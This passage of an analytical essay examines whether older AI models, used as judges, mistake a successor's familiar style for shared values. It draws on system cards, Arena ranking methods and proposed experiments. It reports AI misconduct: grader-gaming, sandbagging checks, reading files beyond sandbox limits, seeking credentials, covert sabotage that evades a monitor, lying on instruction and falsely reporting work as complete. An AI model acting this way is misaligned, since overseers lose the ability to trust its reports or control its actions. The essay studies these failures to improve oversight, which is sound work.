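| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its July update | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 |
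| Mistral Small and Mistral Small 3.2 | 94 |

Choosing between two options is easier than choosing among eight, so the contrast with 81% is larger than it looks. In the Llama and DeepSeek pairs, the successor kept much of its predecessor's voice. Mistral Small is an exception, as nearly every reply could be traced to the version that wrote it. The Claude models differ in size as well as generation, so their figure is less direct evidence about succession.

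These percentages are for single replies, and accuracy improves with more replies. If a classifier is right 66% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 replies would identify the version about 95% of the time. A successor whose style seems the same in one conversation may therefore still differ measurably over a thousand. Testers who choose their own questions need less text. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a method that identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight carefully designed exchanges.

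However, a model acting as a judge may respond differently from a classifier trained to find differences, and it may find a successor familiar for reasons unrelated to their shared family. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that a trained version of OLMo-2 found stories from later stages of its own training more predictable than stories from earlier stages. But a trained model from another family scored the same stories, and its results agreed closely (correlation 0.68). Much of the familiarity came from a style that chatbots share. The training also barely increased the models' preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges.

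A change in voice doesn't imply a change in values either. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems, varying the strength of the training. On prompts unrelated to that training, classifiers could tell the fine-tuned models from the originals about 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged across training strengths. It's hard to see how training on mathematics would have changed either model's values. Classifiers could barely tell apart Llama models trained at neighbouring strengths, with about 52% accuracy, even as the models moved further from the original. A chain of successors could lose the first model's voice in the same way, without any single judge noticing.

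Comparisons between model families support the same conclusion. *Knowing But Not Doing* also gave its ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and measured how often each model's choices favoured each of ten basic values. The results correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, even though the models came from different companies. Models whose writing is easy to tell apart can evidently make very similar choices. Averages over thousands of ordinary dilemmas would hide a rare fault such as the one in the heater example, but they suggest that an unfamiliar style is a poor reason to reject a successor.

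None of the version pairs in the table appears in the two studies of conduct across releases, so the results can't be combined to estimate how often values change while style stays. The strength of a style match as evidence of shared values depends on the share of changed models that keep the old style, which is still unknown. Researchers could start to measure that share with existing materials, by running a classifier like Modarres and colleagues' on ordinary replies from the AuditBench models and the original Llama. If the classifier did little better than chance at telling a model with a serious planted flaw from the original, a judge relying on style might approve that model when it should reject it.

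## What one laboratory's published assessments show

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major Claude model. Its recent cards describe how the company uses older Claude models to check newer ones, what those checks have found, and how it tests the judging models for favouritism. The cards show how far one developer relies on a predecessor's assessment, though OpenAI and Google may work differently. They can't show how often values change while style stays the same, because nobody has a verified account of a released model's values to compare the results with.

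### The jobs that older models do

The two most informative cards are from 2026. The May card covers Claude Opus 4.8, and the September card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

| Job | For Opus 4.8 | For Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening records of training | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| Questioning the new model in invented scenarios | Mythos Preview and a helpful-only Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 and a helpful-only Mythos 5 |
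| Scoring those conversations | The same two models | Mythos 5 |
| Scoring adherence to Claude's constitution | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5, as one score among many |
| Reviewing the draft assessment | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |

A helpful-only model is a version without the usual safeguards, which makes it better at playing a malicious user. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and conduct the company intends Claude to have. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced as its most capable model, is older and stronger than Opus 4.8 and related to it, but is not its direct predecessor.

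The second and third rows of the table describe what Anthropic calls its automated behavioural audit. An investigator model writes the user's messages, sets the instructions and often invents the results of the tools that the new model tries to use. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it on several dozen qualities. The audit of Opus 4.8 included 2,600 of these sessions, based on about 1,300 scenarios. Two Claude models served as investigators, and Anthropic credits the scoring to the same two. It also describes the judge as separate from the investigator, so separate copies presumably did the two jobs. Switching investigators never reversed a significant difference between two tested models. This makes it less likely that those differences came from chance or from the quirks of either investigator, but because both are Claude models, their agreement wouldn't reveal a bias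 they share.

Opus 4.7 also summarised records of its successor's training and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers reading the summaries noticed that Opus 4.8 was speculating about how to satisfy whoever was grading it. In about 0.1% of training episodes, this speculation departed from what the task was meant to achieve. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training, so a predecessor helped expose a fault in its successor. But summaries are less suited to catching omissions. A summary of the evasive heater reply might read "advised the customer to consult the manual", which is true and gives a researcher no reason to look further.

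The constitution test leaves more room for style to influence the scores. Opus 4.7 read about 1,000 conversations with each of four Claude models, including itself. It scored each one on 15 dimensions from −3 (a clear violation) to +3 (complete alignment), with the relevant passages of the constitution in its prompt. Opus 4.8 came first or statistically tied for first on all 15. Simple self-preference can't explain this result, because Opus 4.7 didn't score itself significantly higher than Opus 4.8 on any dimension.

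Some of the dimensions are hard to separate from tone. The helpfulness dimension covers whether the model's behaviour comes from genuine care for the person or from a drive to please. A judge can see only what a model writes and does, and sympathetic phrases like those in the evasive heater reply could pass for care. Other dimensions are more concrete, such as whether the model refuses to cross fixed boundaries however a request is framed. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases, and that a model may score higher simply because it reasons like its grader. It doubts that this explains much of Opus 4.8's lead, citing its self-preference test.

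### What Mythos 5 found in its successor

The September audit was larger, at about 4,100 sessions per model, but it relied on a single judge. Mythos 5 scored the overall conduct of its successor, Mythos 5.1, as better than its own and slightly worse than Opus 5's, another recent Claude model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than Opus 5. It was also quicker to accept claims of permission that it couldn't verify, and slightly more willing to act without required human approval.

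A predecessor can therefore score its successor poorly, so it doesn't simply pass whatever sounds like Claude. But this doesn't show that its scores are at the right level. All the models in the comparison were Claude models, so a bonus for a familiar voice would have raised every score and left the ranking almost unchanged. Anthropic itself treats the scores mainly as a way to compare models. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because every conversation is scored on almost every dimension, so a chat about personal finances also gets a score for political propaganda.

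The same audit gives some evidence on whether tone drives the other scores. Mythos 5 rated its successor as less warm, less funny and more inclined to moralise than itself, but gave it better marks for overall conduct and often for qualities such as acting in the user's interest. In the experiment with sarcastic answers described earlier, an unpleasant tone reduced the score almost to zero. If tone had that much influence here, the marks for conduct should have fallen too. The comparison is limited because all of these models presumably still sound like Claude, and the loss of warmth may have been slight.

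People can also make the reverse error and reject a model because its voice has changed. A GPT-4o user who took the replacement's different tone as proof that it cared less about them made this error, unless the replacement also behaved worse. We can't tell from the protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal how many users drew that conclusion, because someone can miss a familiar voice, or resent not being asked before losing it, and still make no judgement about the new model's values.

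Anthropic closely monitors Claude's voice. People who tried early versions of Opus 4.8 complained of a colder tone and too much hedging, and the audit includes scores for warmth, humour and the loss of character in long conversations. A successor has therefore usually passed some check on its style before release. As explained earlier, this makes its familiar voice weaker evidence about its values.

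In the September card, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models on the audit's measures of misleading users. But it had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then presses it to contradict that belief. Mythos 5.1 more often wrote false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt asked for them. Its reasoning showed that it knew the claims were false and considered the harm low.

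Both results may be right, because lying unprompted differs from lying on instruction. Lying on instruction is closer to the heater example, in which a company tells its model to keep quiet. A developer checking whether a successor still resists such instructions would learn more from MASK than from a general impression of the successor's honesty.

### A predecessor reads the draft

Anthropic also asks an older model to check its written assessment. For the September card, it gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, which contained most of the staff's discussion of the tests. Mythos 5 could send copies of itself to investigate particular points. Anthropic told it to look for material misrepresentations and missing concerns, then write a short opinion that the company could publish.

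Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and unusually candid, and reported that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its criticisms concerned what Anthropic had left out:

- Staff had grouped an incident from outside testing with two similar observations, but the draft described only the incident individually.
- The draft omitted a borderline audit result about sensitive content.
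- The list of the audit's blind spots left out some known gaps, including thin coverage of rare but serious behaviour.

Anthropic published the criticisms with its replies. It needed a third party's approval to describe the two other observations and considered both less concerning than the reported incident. It had left out the audit result because that result was within the range expected by chance. It also replied that no feasible number of tests could measure rare behaviour well.

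The reviewer was asked to check the company's account of Mythos 5.1 by comparing a document with internal messages, so a positive verdict doesn't mean that it examined the successor's values and approved of them. The successor's style matters less here too, because the reviewer was judging Anthropic's prose and numbers. The main weakness is that a fault that nobody had noticed could not appear in the draft or the discussions. The third criticism still matters, because an audit with thin coverage of rare behaviour could easily miss a fault that appears only with certain subjects or formats, as in the experiments on conditional misalignment.

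In an earlier attempt at reviewing the Opus 4.8 card, the Claude model doing the review found information about its review of the previous card and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic then told it to avoid earlier reviews. Under that instruction, Mythos Preview wrote that no test measured whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. A reviewer that copies its last verdict will pass a changed successor for reasons unrelated to style, and a developer may not notice if the verdict sounds plausible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude, so the practice now extends beyond individual models.

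### The test for self-preference

Anthropic's main evidence that its judges are fair comes from an experiment in which a judge scores the same transcript twice on a ten-point scale. The judge is told once that Claude produced the transcript and once that a different company's model did. The transcripts show an AI agent at work, including unacceptable acts such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. Since only the stated author changes, a higher score for Claude would show that the judge is lenient towards its own kind.

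Anthropic ran four versions of the test for Opus 4.8, varying whether the judge was told that it was Claude itself and whether it could reason before giving a score.

| Judge | Extra points when told that Claude wrote the transcript |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | A measurable amount, more than the next three models |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Less than 0.2 |
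| Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4, depending on the version |
| Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 |

The first three rows come from *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, and the rest come from Anthropic's own cards. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. The bias was 0.1 points, or 1% of the scale, which is enough to change a decision only when a score is already very close to the pass mark. Mythos 5 did the judging in that card, so Mythos 5.1's leniency would matter less for its own assessment than for that of a later model, if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 as the judge.

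Opus 4.7, which scored Opus 4.8 against the constitution, also showed the clearest recent bias. The largest measured bias, 0.4 points out of ten, would be about 0.24 points on the constitution test's six-point range if it scaled proportionally. Since that test compared only Claude models, leniency towards Claude would have raised all four scores together. As a share of the scale, the bias is similar to the bonus that Opus 4.7 gave its "own" selections in Chae and colleagues' story experiment.

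### What a label test leaves out

The test measures the effect of telling a judge who wrote something. Anthropic has stated a broader worry that a judge might be lenient towards another Claude model because it recognises their shared idiosyncrasies, with or without a label. But the experiment was designed to exclude recognition without a label. A small Haiku-class model, different from every model under test, wrote the transcripts so that no judge would score its own work.

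This design isolates the effect of the label well. But the transcript's wording is identical in both conditions, so any effect of style disappears when Anthropic subtracts one score from the other. If a judge and a successor share a mistaken view of what is acceptable, that error disappears too, because the judge will miss the fault under either label. Some invented scores for one bad transcript, which deserves 3 out of 10, show the problem.

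| Judge | Told Claude wrote it | Told another model wrote it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the conduct correctly | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Adds one point for a familiar style | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Shares the mistake and sees nothing wrong | 8.1 | 8.0 | 0.1 |

All three judges get the same result on the self-preference test, although the third would approve a model that misleads its users. The test can therefore support Anthropic's view that Opus 4.7's biases had little effect on the constitution scores only for the part of those biases that depends on a label. The experiments on open-weight models described earlier found family preference without any labels, so the part that doesn't depend on a label may well be larger. To measure the effect of style, Anthropic would have to change the wording while keeping the label and the conduct fixed.

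Claude models can pick up on style when asked to. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 rate how likely various sessions were to be artificial tests, and it easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones. The company attributes this largely to subtle stylistic and narrative clues in text written by language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.8 could tell real records of use from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. These results show that text still contains a good deal of information about its source when the author's name is withheld, but they don't show that these clues affect a model's verdicts.

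A label might have less effect in this experiment than in ordinary use. If the Haiku-class model's transcripts sound like Claude, a judge may discount the statement that another company's model wrote them. The two conditions would then be more alike than Anthropic intended, and the experiment would underestimate the bias. Nobody has tested this.

### Human readers and outside testers

Human review is the most natural safeguard against a biased judge. Anthropic's staff read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts that the tests produced for the September card, so much depends on how they choose which ones to read. In one check on Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview graded 780 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and a researcher then reviewed the five that scored above a low threshold. This procedure corrects the judge's false alarms but does much less about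 transcripts it wrongly clears, because each of those looks the same as the other 774 or so that nobody was asked to review. Reading a random sample of cleared transcripts would help more.

In a separate round of tests on Opus 4.8, the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute used Petri, a public version of the audit, with 346 scenarios. Opus 4.7 and two models from other companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each scored every conversation. Opus 4.8 was the best-aligned publicly accessible model on nearly all of the six measures. The published figures average the three judges' scores, so they don't show whether Opus 4.7 scored its successor more favourably than the other two did. But for one judge's favouritism to account for the whole of a lead, it would have to be three times the size of that lead.

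Some outside tests look for particular acts, so a model's tone has less effect on the result. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of Opus 4.8 would sabotage safety research while working as a research assistant in a fictional AI company. It never started to do so on its own. When the record already contained the start of a sabotage attempt, Opus 4.8 continued it 1% of the time, compared with 0% for Opus 4.7 and 7% for Mythos Preview.

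The company Andon Labs watched Opus 4.8 run a simulated retail business and found no clear cases of the misconduct it had seen in other recent models. Anthropic had found that training in business skills contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7, and left that training out for Opus 4.8. A predecessor can therefore be a poor standard for its successor, since Anthropic wanted Opus 4.8's values to differ in this respect from those of Opus 4.7, the model that was scoring it.

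According to the September card, external evaluators also caught recent incidents that Anthropic's internal evaluations had missed. These include problems in cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic had already disclosed, and a milder case involving Fable 5.1. A partner had placed the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but allowed it to send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used the compiler to read files that it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model hid nothing and altered nothing beyond its task. But the wider set of incidents led the company to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

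Anthropic's account does not link these misses to style. The audit had limited coverage of impossible tasks and very long ones, and a judge can't mark down conduct that isn't in its transcripts. When the partner searched its older records, it found that Fable 5 had used the same trick. Because the fault was inherited, a test of whether Fable 5.1 behaved like its predecessor would have correctly shown that it did, but missed the problem. Such a test would also miss a weakness that Anthropic found in tasks where a model operates a computer screen. When faced with a login page and no password, every released Claude model in the test tried to obtain credentials in 100% of the tasks.

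Older models also miss things because they are less capable. About half of the computer-use exercises in Mythos 5.1's training either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Anthropic had tested such exercises with older models, which couldn't find some of the loopholes. It has since found that weaker models discover more of them when given more computing time and better instructions.

A further test used Opus 4.8 as a monitor. Newer and older Claude models received an ordinary job on a Linux computer, along with secret instructions to do something harmful, such as stealing a password, without the monitor noticing. With its reasoning switched off, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task in roughly half of its attempts. It did so undetected in about 22% of all attempts, more than any earlier Claude model, so the monitor missed more than two in five of the successes. The researchers had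 searched for instructions that would make each model as stealthy as possible, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They show that an older judge can fail against a more skilful successor even if the judge is unbiased.

Anthropic has one method that doesn't depend on the successor's words. A Claude-based investigator reads a transcript together with rough English translations of the network's internal activity. On an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model represented a caveat as important and then left it out of its reply, as the evasive heater model does. The investigator looked mostly at transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so the method has not yet been shown to find an omission in a reply that everyone considered good.

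### Measuring each model against the last

Later releases also combined strong overall scores with some weaknesses that those scores did not reveal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit results of any model up to September, after the company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, also tested the model before release. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

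The cards usually present the case for a new model's safety as a list of changes since the previous model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November system card, likes this format but worries that it favours old conclusions, because when each change looks small enough to dismiss, the company can keep using an argument that is no longer convincing. The same problem appeared in the heater chain described earlier, with a judge's scores instead of a company's reasoning. The August risk report contains a related argument, that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the models the report covers. That experience is reasonable evidence if the earlier models were well understood and the new training resembles the old. The evidence becomes weaker as the training changes, even if the new model sounds familiar.

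Anthropic has one set of measurements in which a slow drift would be hard to miss. For the September card, it used the same judge to score training records from every model since Opus 4.6, with narrow questions such as whether the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On exercises shared by all the models, the rate of such lies fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The judge was still a Claude model, but the standard stayed the same across releases, and the question was about facts in the record.

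## Methods for taking style out of the verdict

A developer who suspects that style is distorting a judge's verdicts can estimate and subtract its effect, make the texts sound alike, judge the models by what they do instead of what they write, or use other judges.

### Style control in public rankings

The subtraction method comes from public rankings of chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, examined in *Does style matter?* (2024) why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude models lower than many users expected.

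The site's rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from the difference:

> chance that A beats B = logistic(strength of A − strength of B)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability, and a difference of zero gives 50%. Style control adds one term for each feature of style:

> chance that A beats B = logistic(difference in strength + style coefficient × difference in style)

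Suppose a warm successor is stronger than a rival by 0.2 log-odds and gains another 0.5 from its style. It wins 67% of the votes, because logistic(0.7) is 0.67. If we set the style difference to zero, the win rate falls to logistic(0.2), or 55%. Style therefore accounts for 12 of the 17 percentage points by which the successor beat an even split.

LMSYS controlled for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided the difference between two answers on each feature by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, and no layout feature exceeded 0.031. A length advantage of one unit on this scale would raise an even chance of winning to 56%. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude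 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The regression used on human votes in Chatbot Arena also works on an AI judge's verdicts. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied a version of it to a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Their regression has one term for the model, one for the difference in length between the two answers and one for the difficulty of the instruction. They corrected the win rate by setting the length term to zero and recalculating.

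Without the length correction, a model could change its score by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

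### Current practice

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has since extended its list of controls. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Other public rankings also control for style, including the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

The right correction depends on the setting. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. If a developer estimates a style coefficient from casual conversations, it may likewise be wrong for conversations about safety.

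A change Arena made in May 2026 is closer to the problem of a predecessor and its successor. Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through, with two randomly chosen models answering the user's next message. A model did better if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for a shared developer to remove this advantage, but did not explain the cause in its changelog. Users may have got used to the earlier model's style, or a model may be better at continuing a chat that another model from the same developer began.

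A developer could include a similar term when analysing a predecessor's verdicts. Spiliopoulou and colleagues have a regression for this purpose:

> judge's score = judge's strictness + sensitivity × human score + bonus for its own text + bonus for its family's text

The formula leaves out a small adjustment for the quality being rated. The formula needs human scores for a sample of the texts, because otherwise it can't distinguish a bonus for related models from a correct judgement that they are better. Software is less of an obstacle, since the code behind LMArena's style-controlled rankings is freely available in *Arena-Rank*.

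### When the correction removes too much or too little

Style control requires each model's answers to vary in style. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length control needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. A successor that always uses the familiar voice would fail the equivalent requirement for style. If its total advantage is 0.7, the regression could attribute 0.2 to substance and 0.5 to style, or 0.6 to substance and 0.1 to style, and fit the verdicts equally well.

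Arena partly avoids this by estimating one style coefficient from all models together, but it must then assume that style has the same effect for each of them. That assumption would be wrong for a judge that responds to its own family's voice in particular. The better solution is to prompt the model for answers in both styles, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests doing for length. A developer could ask the successor to answer the same heater customers both warmly and curtly. If it disclosed the fault in one voice and hid it in the other, the developer would learn something about its values, and the style correction shouldn't remove that difference.

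The regression can also discount bad conduct that comes with an unusual style. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for mostly useless answers. The length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the failures to the answers' shortness. A penalty on large length effects reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The same error could occur without anyone manipulating the test if a successor became curt whenever it hid a fault, because the regression might attribute its low scores to the curtness.

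Correcting for style can discard real quality, even when it is done honestly. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of GPT-4 answer with its standard answers and asked people to judge the same pairs.

| GPT-4's instructions | Win rate with people (%) | With an AI judge (%) | With the AI judge after length control (%) |
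|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

People preferred the last kind of answer two thirds of the time, but with length control it scored slightly worse than the standard one. The extra text evidently contained information that readers wanted. In this experiment, the uncorrected judge was much closer to people's preferences than the corrected one.

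Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths before the comparison instead. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and compared every answer with a reference from its own band. The judge's win rates then differed from people's by about one point on average. However, an answer that has to fill 900 words or fit into 150 may say something different. The study also used GPT-4 as both judge and baseline, so its results may reflect that model's preferences.

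Tone is a harder problem than length because it can be a product of values. A third heater reply might give the warning but mock the customer for needing to ask. The mockery is part of the reply's style, but a model that regularly shows contempt for users has arguably changed in a way that matters. Hu and colleagues treat offensive language in an aggressive tone as a defect of quality, while sentiment control subtracts negative sentiment as a feature of style. Arena warns that positive sentiment may go with better answers, in which case the control would remove some quality too.

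Suppose that, in the earlier example, 0.3 of the successor's 0.5 style advantage comes from treating users with respect, and the developer wants to count it. The correct win rate is then logistic(0.5), or 62%, but full style control gives 55% and no control gives 67%. The developer has to decide how much of a tone should count as values, because a regression can't settle that. It is preferable to decide before seeing which choice favours the new model, and the developer can publish both the controlled and the uncontrolled result.

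### Rewriting both texts in one voice

A more direct approach is to have another model rewrite both replies in the same neutral voice before the judge reads them. This can remove features of style that nobody thought to list, such as favourite phrases or a habit of thanking the user.

The best evidence for rewriting answers in a neutral voice is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which rewriting reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Neither of the two styles they used was neutral, so the experiment doesn't show how well a neutral voice would work. The reference verdicts were also imperfect, which makes the smaller remaining biases uncertain. In a separate check, the usual panel of three models agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

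When Eiras and colleagues rewrote harmful replies as stories, most of the judges missed more of them. Rewriting both models' replies in the same voice can therefore be fair to both and still, depending on the voice, make it harder to see what either of them did.

The main danger is that the rewriter changes the content. Even in Ji and colleagues' benchmark, about 7% of the style-only rewrites failed a human check of their substance. An error rate of that size could easily exceed the difference a developer is trying to measure. Suppose a sound successor warns 98% of heater customers and the rewriter drops the warning from 3% of those replies. The successor would then appear to hide the fault from about 5% of customers instead of 2%.

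It would be worse if the rewriter erred in the other direction and improved a bad reply. The evasive reply tells the customer that the manual is the best guide. A rewriter trying to be clear and helpful might turn this into "check the manual for known faults before leaving the heater on", which is much closer to a warning. The judge would then pass a reply that the customer never received. A rewriter that removes hedges as verbal habits may also remove a real statement of doubt.

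A developer can reduce these errors by listing the facts and instructions in each reply before and after rewriting, and discarding any pair whose lists differ. If a model makes the lists, people should check a sample, particularly of replies that omit something. Once the lists exist, it may be simpler to have the judge score them. The content-only rubric described earlier serves much the same purpose without altering the text.

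### Judging actions instead of prose

A developer can keep a model's style from swaying the judge by withholding the model's prose. For models that work as agents, the developer can record which files the model opened, which commands it ran and whether it asked for permission, and leave the model's own account of the work out of the judge's prompt. For models that only talk, a test can ask for bare choices, as Facchini's investment experiment did.

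*ODCV-Bench* applies this idea to conflicts between a performance target and a rule. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent could meet the target more easily by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Some versions tell the agent to optimise the target, while others only put pressure on it to do so. The heater company's instruction to keep quiet creates a similar conflict. A developer could run such scenarios on both predecessor and successor and compare how often each breaks the rule.

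Arena has ranked agents partly by their conduct since June 2026. Arena assigns models to users' tasks at random, so that differences in the difficulty of the tasks average out, and then measures what happens in each session. The original ranking combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent carried out corrections
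- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

Style can still affect the first two, since a user may be more likely to praise a friendly agent than a brusque one that did equally good work. But calls to nonexistent tools appear in the log regardless of how the agent writes.

Logs also need interpretation. Arena originally used simple rules to decide whether a failed command was the agent's mistake. These rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and they missed errors that other commands had hidden. In October 2026 Arena replaced them with a language model that considers the purpose and result of each command. This made the measure more accurate but reintroduced an AI judge. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests 24 models in 904 scenarios, acknowledges that both people and AI systems can be biased when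 they interpret behaviour, so it compares its own AI scoring with human judgements.

A judge can detect some faults only by comparing what a model did with what it said it did. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent leaves part of a job undone but presents the result as complete. From the log alone, a judge would see unfinished work, which may be innocent, and from the final message alone it would see nothing wrong. It needs both, but it can first use the log to list what the agent finished and then check the message against that list. Arena's Alignment Index, a ranking introduced in October 2026, includes this kind of deceptive completion along with unauthorised actions and false attribution.

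The heater case is harder because the reply is the action. A developer could get an outcome to judge by having a simulated customer read the reply and decide whether to unplug the heater. If the simulated customer is a language model, a warm voice may reassure it too. That isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, since the same voice might reassure a real customer, and the developer wants to know whether she ends up safe.

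It is still unclear how much bias this approach removes. The natural test would be to show one judge the same sessions twice, with and without the agent's own account, and count how many verdicts change.

### Adding judges from other families

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. If a predecessor's family preference adds 6.7 points to a successor's win rate, averaging its verdicts with those of two unbiased outsiders cuts the increase to about 2.2 points. Awuni and colleagues found that who is on a panel can decide many close comparisons. A panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate reached a different result from a panel balanced across four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from an otherwise balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the results.

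However, averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. The five judges in Soumik's formatting test came from four developers, yet a panel of all five would still have favoured formatting by an average of 53 points. A panel also wouldn't correct for a warm voice that every judge likes, or for the mistakes that models from different families often share.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a panel:

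> effective number of judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation between their errors)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 between them count as about two independent judges. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli on this problem, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, and an earlier finding that a diverse panel can outperform a single judge.

A panel may be more useful if the developer doesn't average its verdicts. Suppose the predecessor passes a set of conversations and two outsiders fail them. An average might still pass the successor, but the disagreement is a good reason for a person to read those conversations. The outsiders may be wrong, for example because their developers trained them to follow a company's instructions more strictly. Even then, the person would read conversations that a review of only the predecessor's low scores would miss.

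### An experiment that would test the question directly

None of these remedies shows how often a predecessor mistakes a successor's familiar style for shared values. To measure that, researchers would need successors with all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar style and shared or different values.

Researchers could start from one model and train its voice and its conduct separately. One set of training examples would either preserve the predecessor's warm voice or replace it with a curt one. The other would either preserve its habit of disclosing faults or teach it to hide them when a company asks. The researchers would then check both changes without an AI judge. They could use a simple classifier to test whether the voice had changed, and count the customers who were warned of a fault to test whether the conduct had.

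The predecessor and an unrelated model would next read conversations from each successor without names attached. Both would get the same written description of how the predecessor behaves in such cases, but none of its replies, and would decide whether each successor had kept the predecessor's values. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| Successor | Accepted by the predecessor (%) | Accepted by the unrelated model (%) |
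|---|---|---|
| Same style, values kept | 95 | 90 |
| Same style, values changed | 60 | 35 |
| Different style, values kept | 70 | 85 |
| Different style, values changed | 20 | 25 |

We measure the effect of values on the predecessor's verdicts by comparing successors that share a style. Keeping the predecessor's values raises acceptance by 35 points when the style is familiar (95 − 60) and by 50 points when it is unfamiliar (70 − 20), an average of 42.5 points. We measure the effect of style by comparing successors with the same values. A familiar style raises acceptance by 25 points when the values are intact (95 − 70) and by 40 points when they have changed (60 − 20), an average of 32.5 points.

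This predecessor would respond more to values than to style, but it would still be a poor safeguard. It would wrongly accept 60% of unsound successors with a familiar voice and 20% of those with an unfamiliar one. It would also wrongly reject 30% of sound successors with an unfamiliar voice.

The false-acceptance rate is different from the share of accepted models whose values have changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 successors, 945 sounded familiar and 90 of those had changed values. A judge with these acceptance rates would pass 54 of the 90 and about 812 of the other 855. About 6% of the models it passed would have changed values, only a modest improvement on the 9.5% among all the familiar-sounding models.

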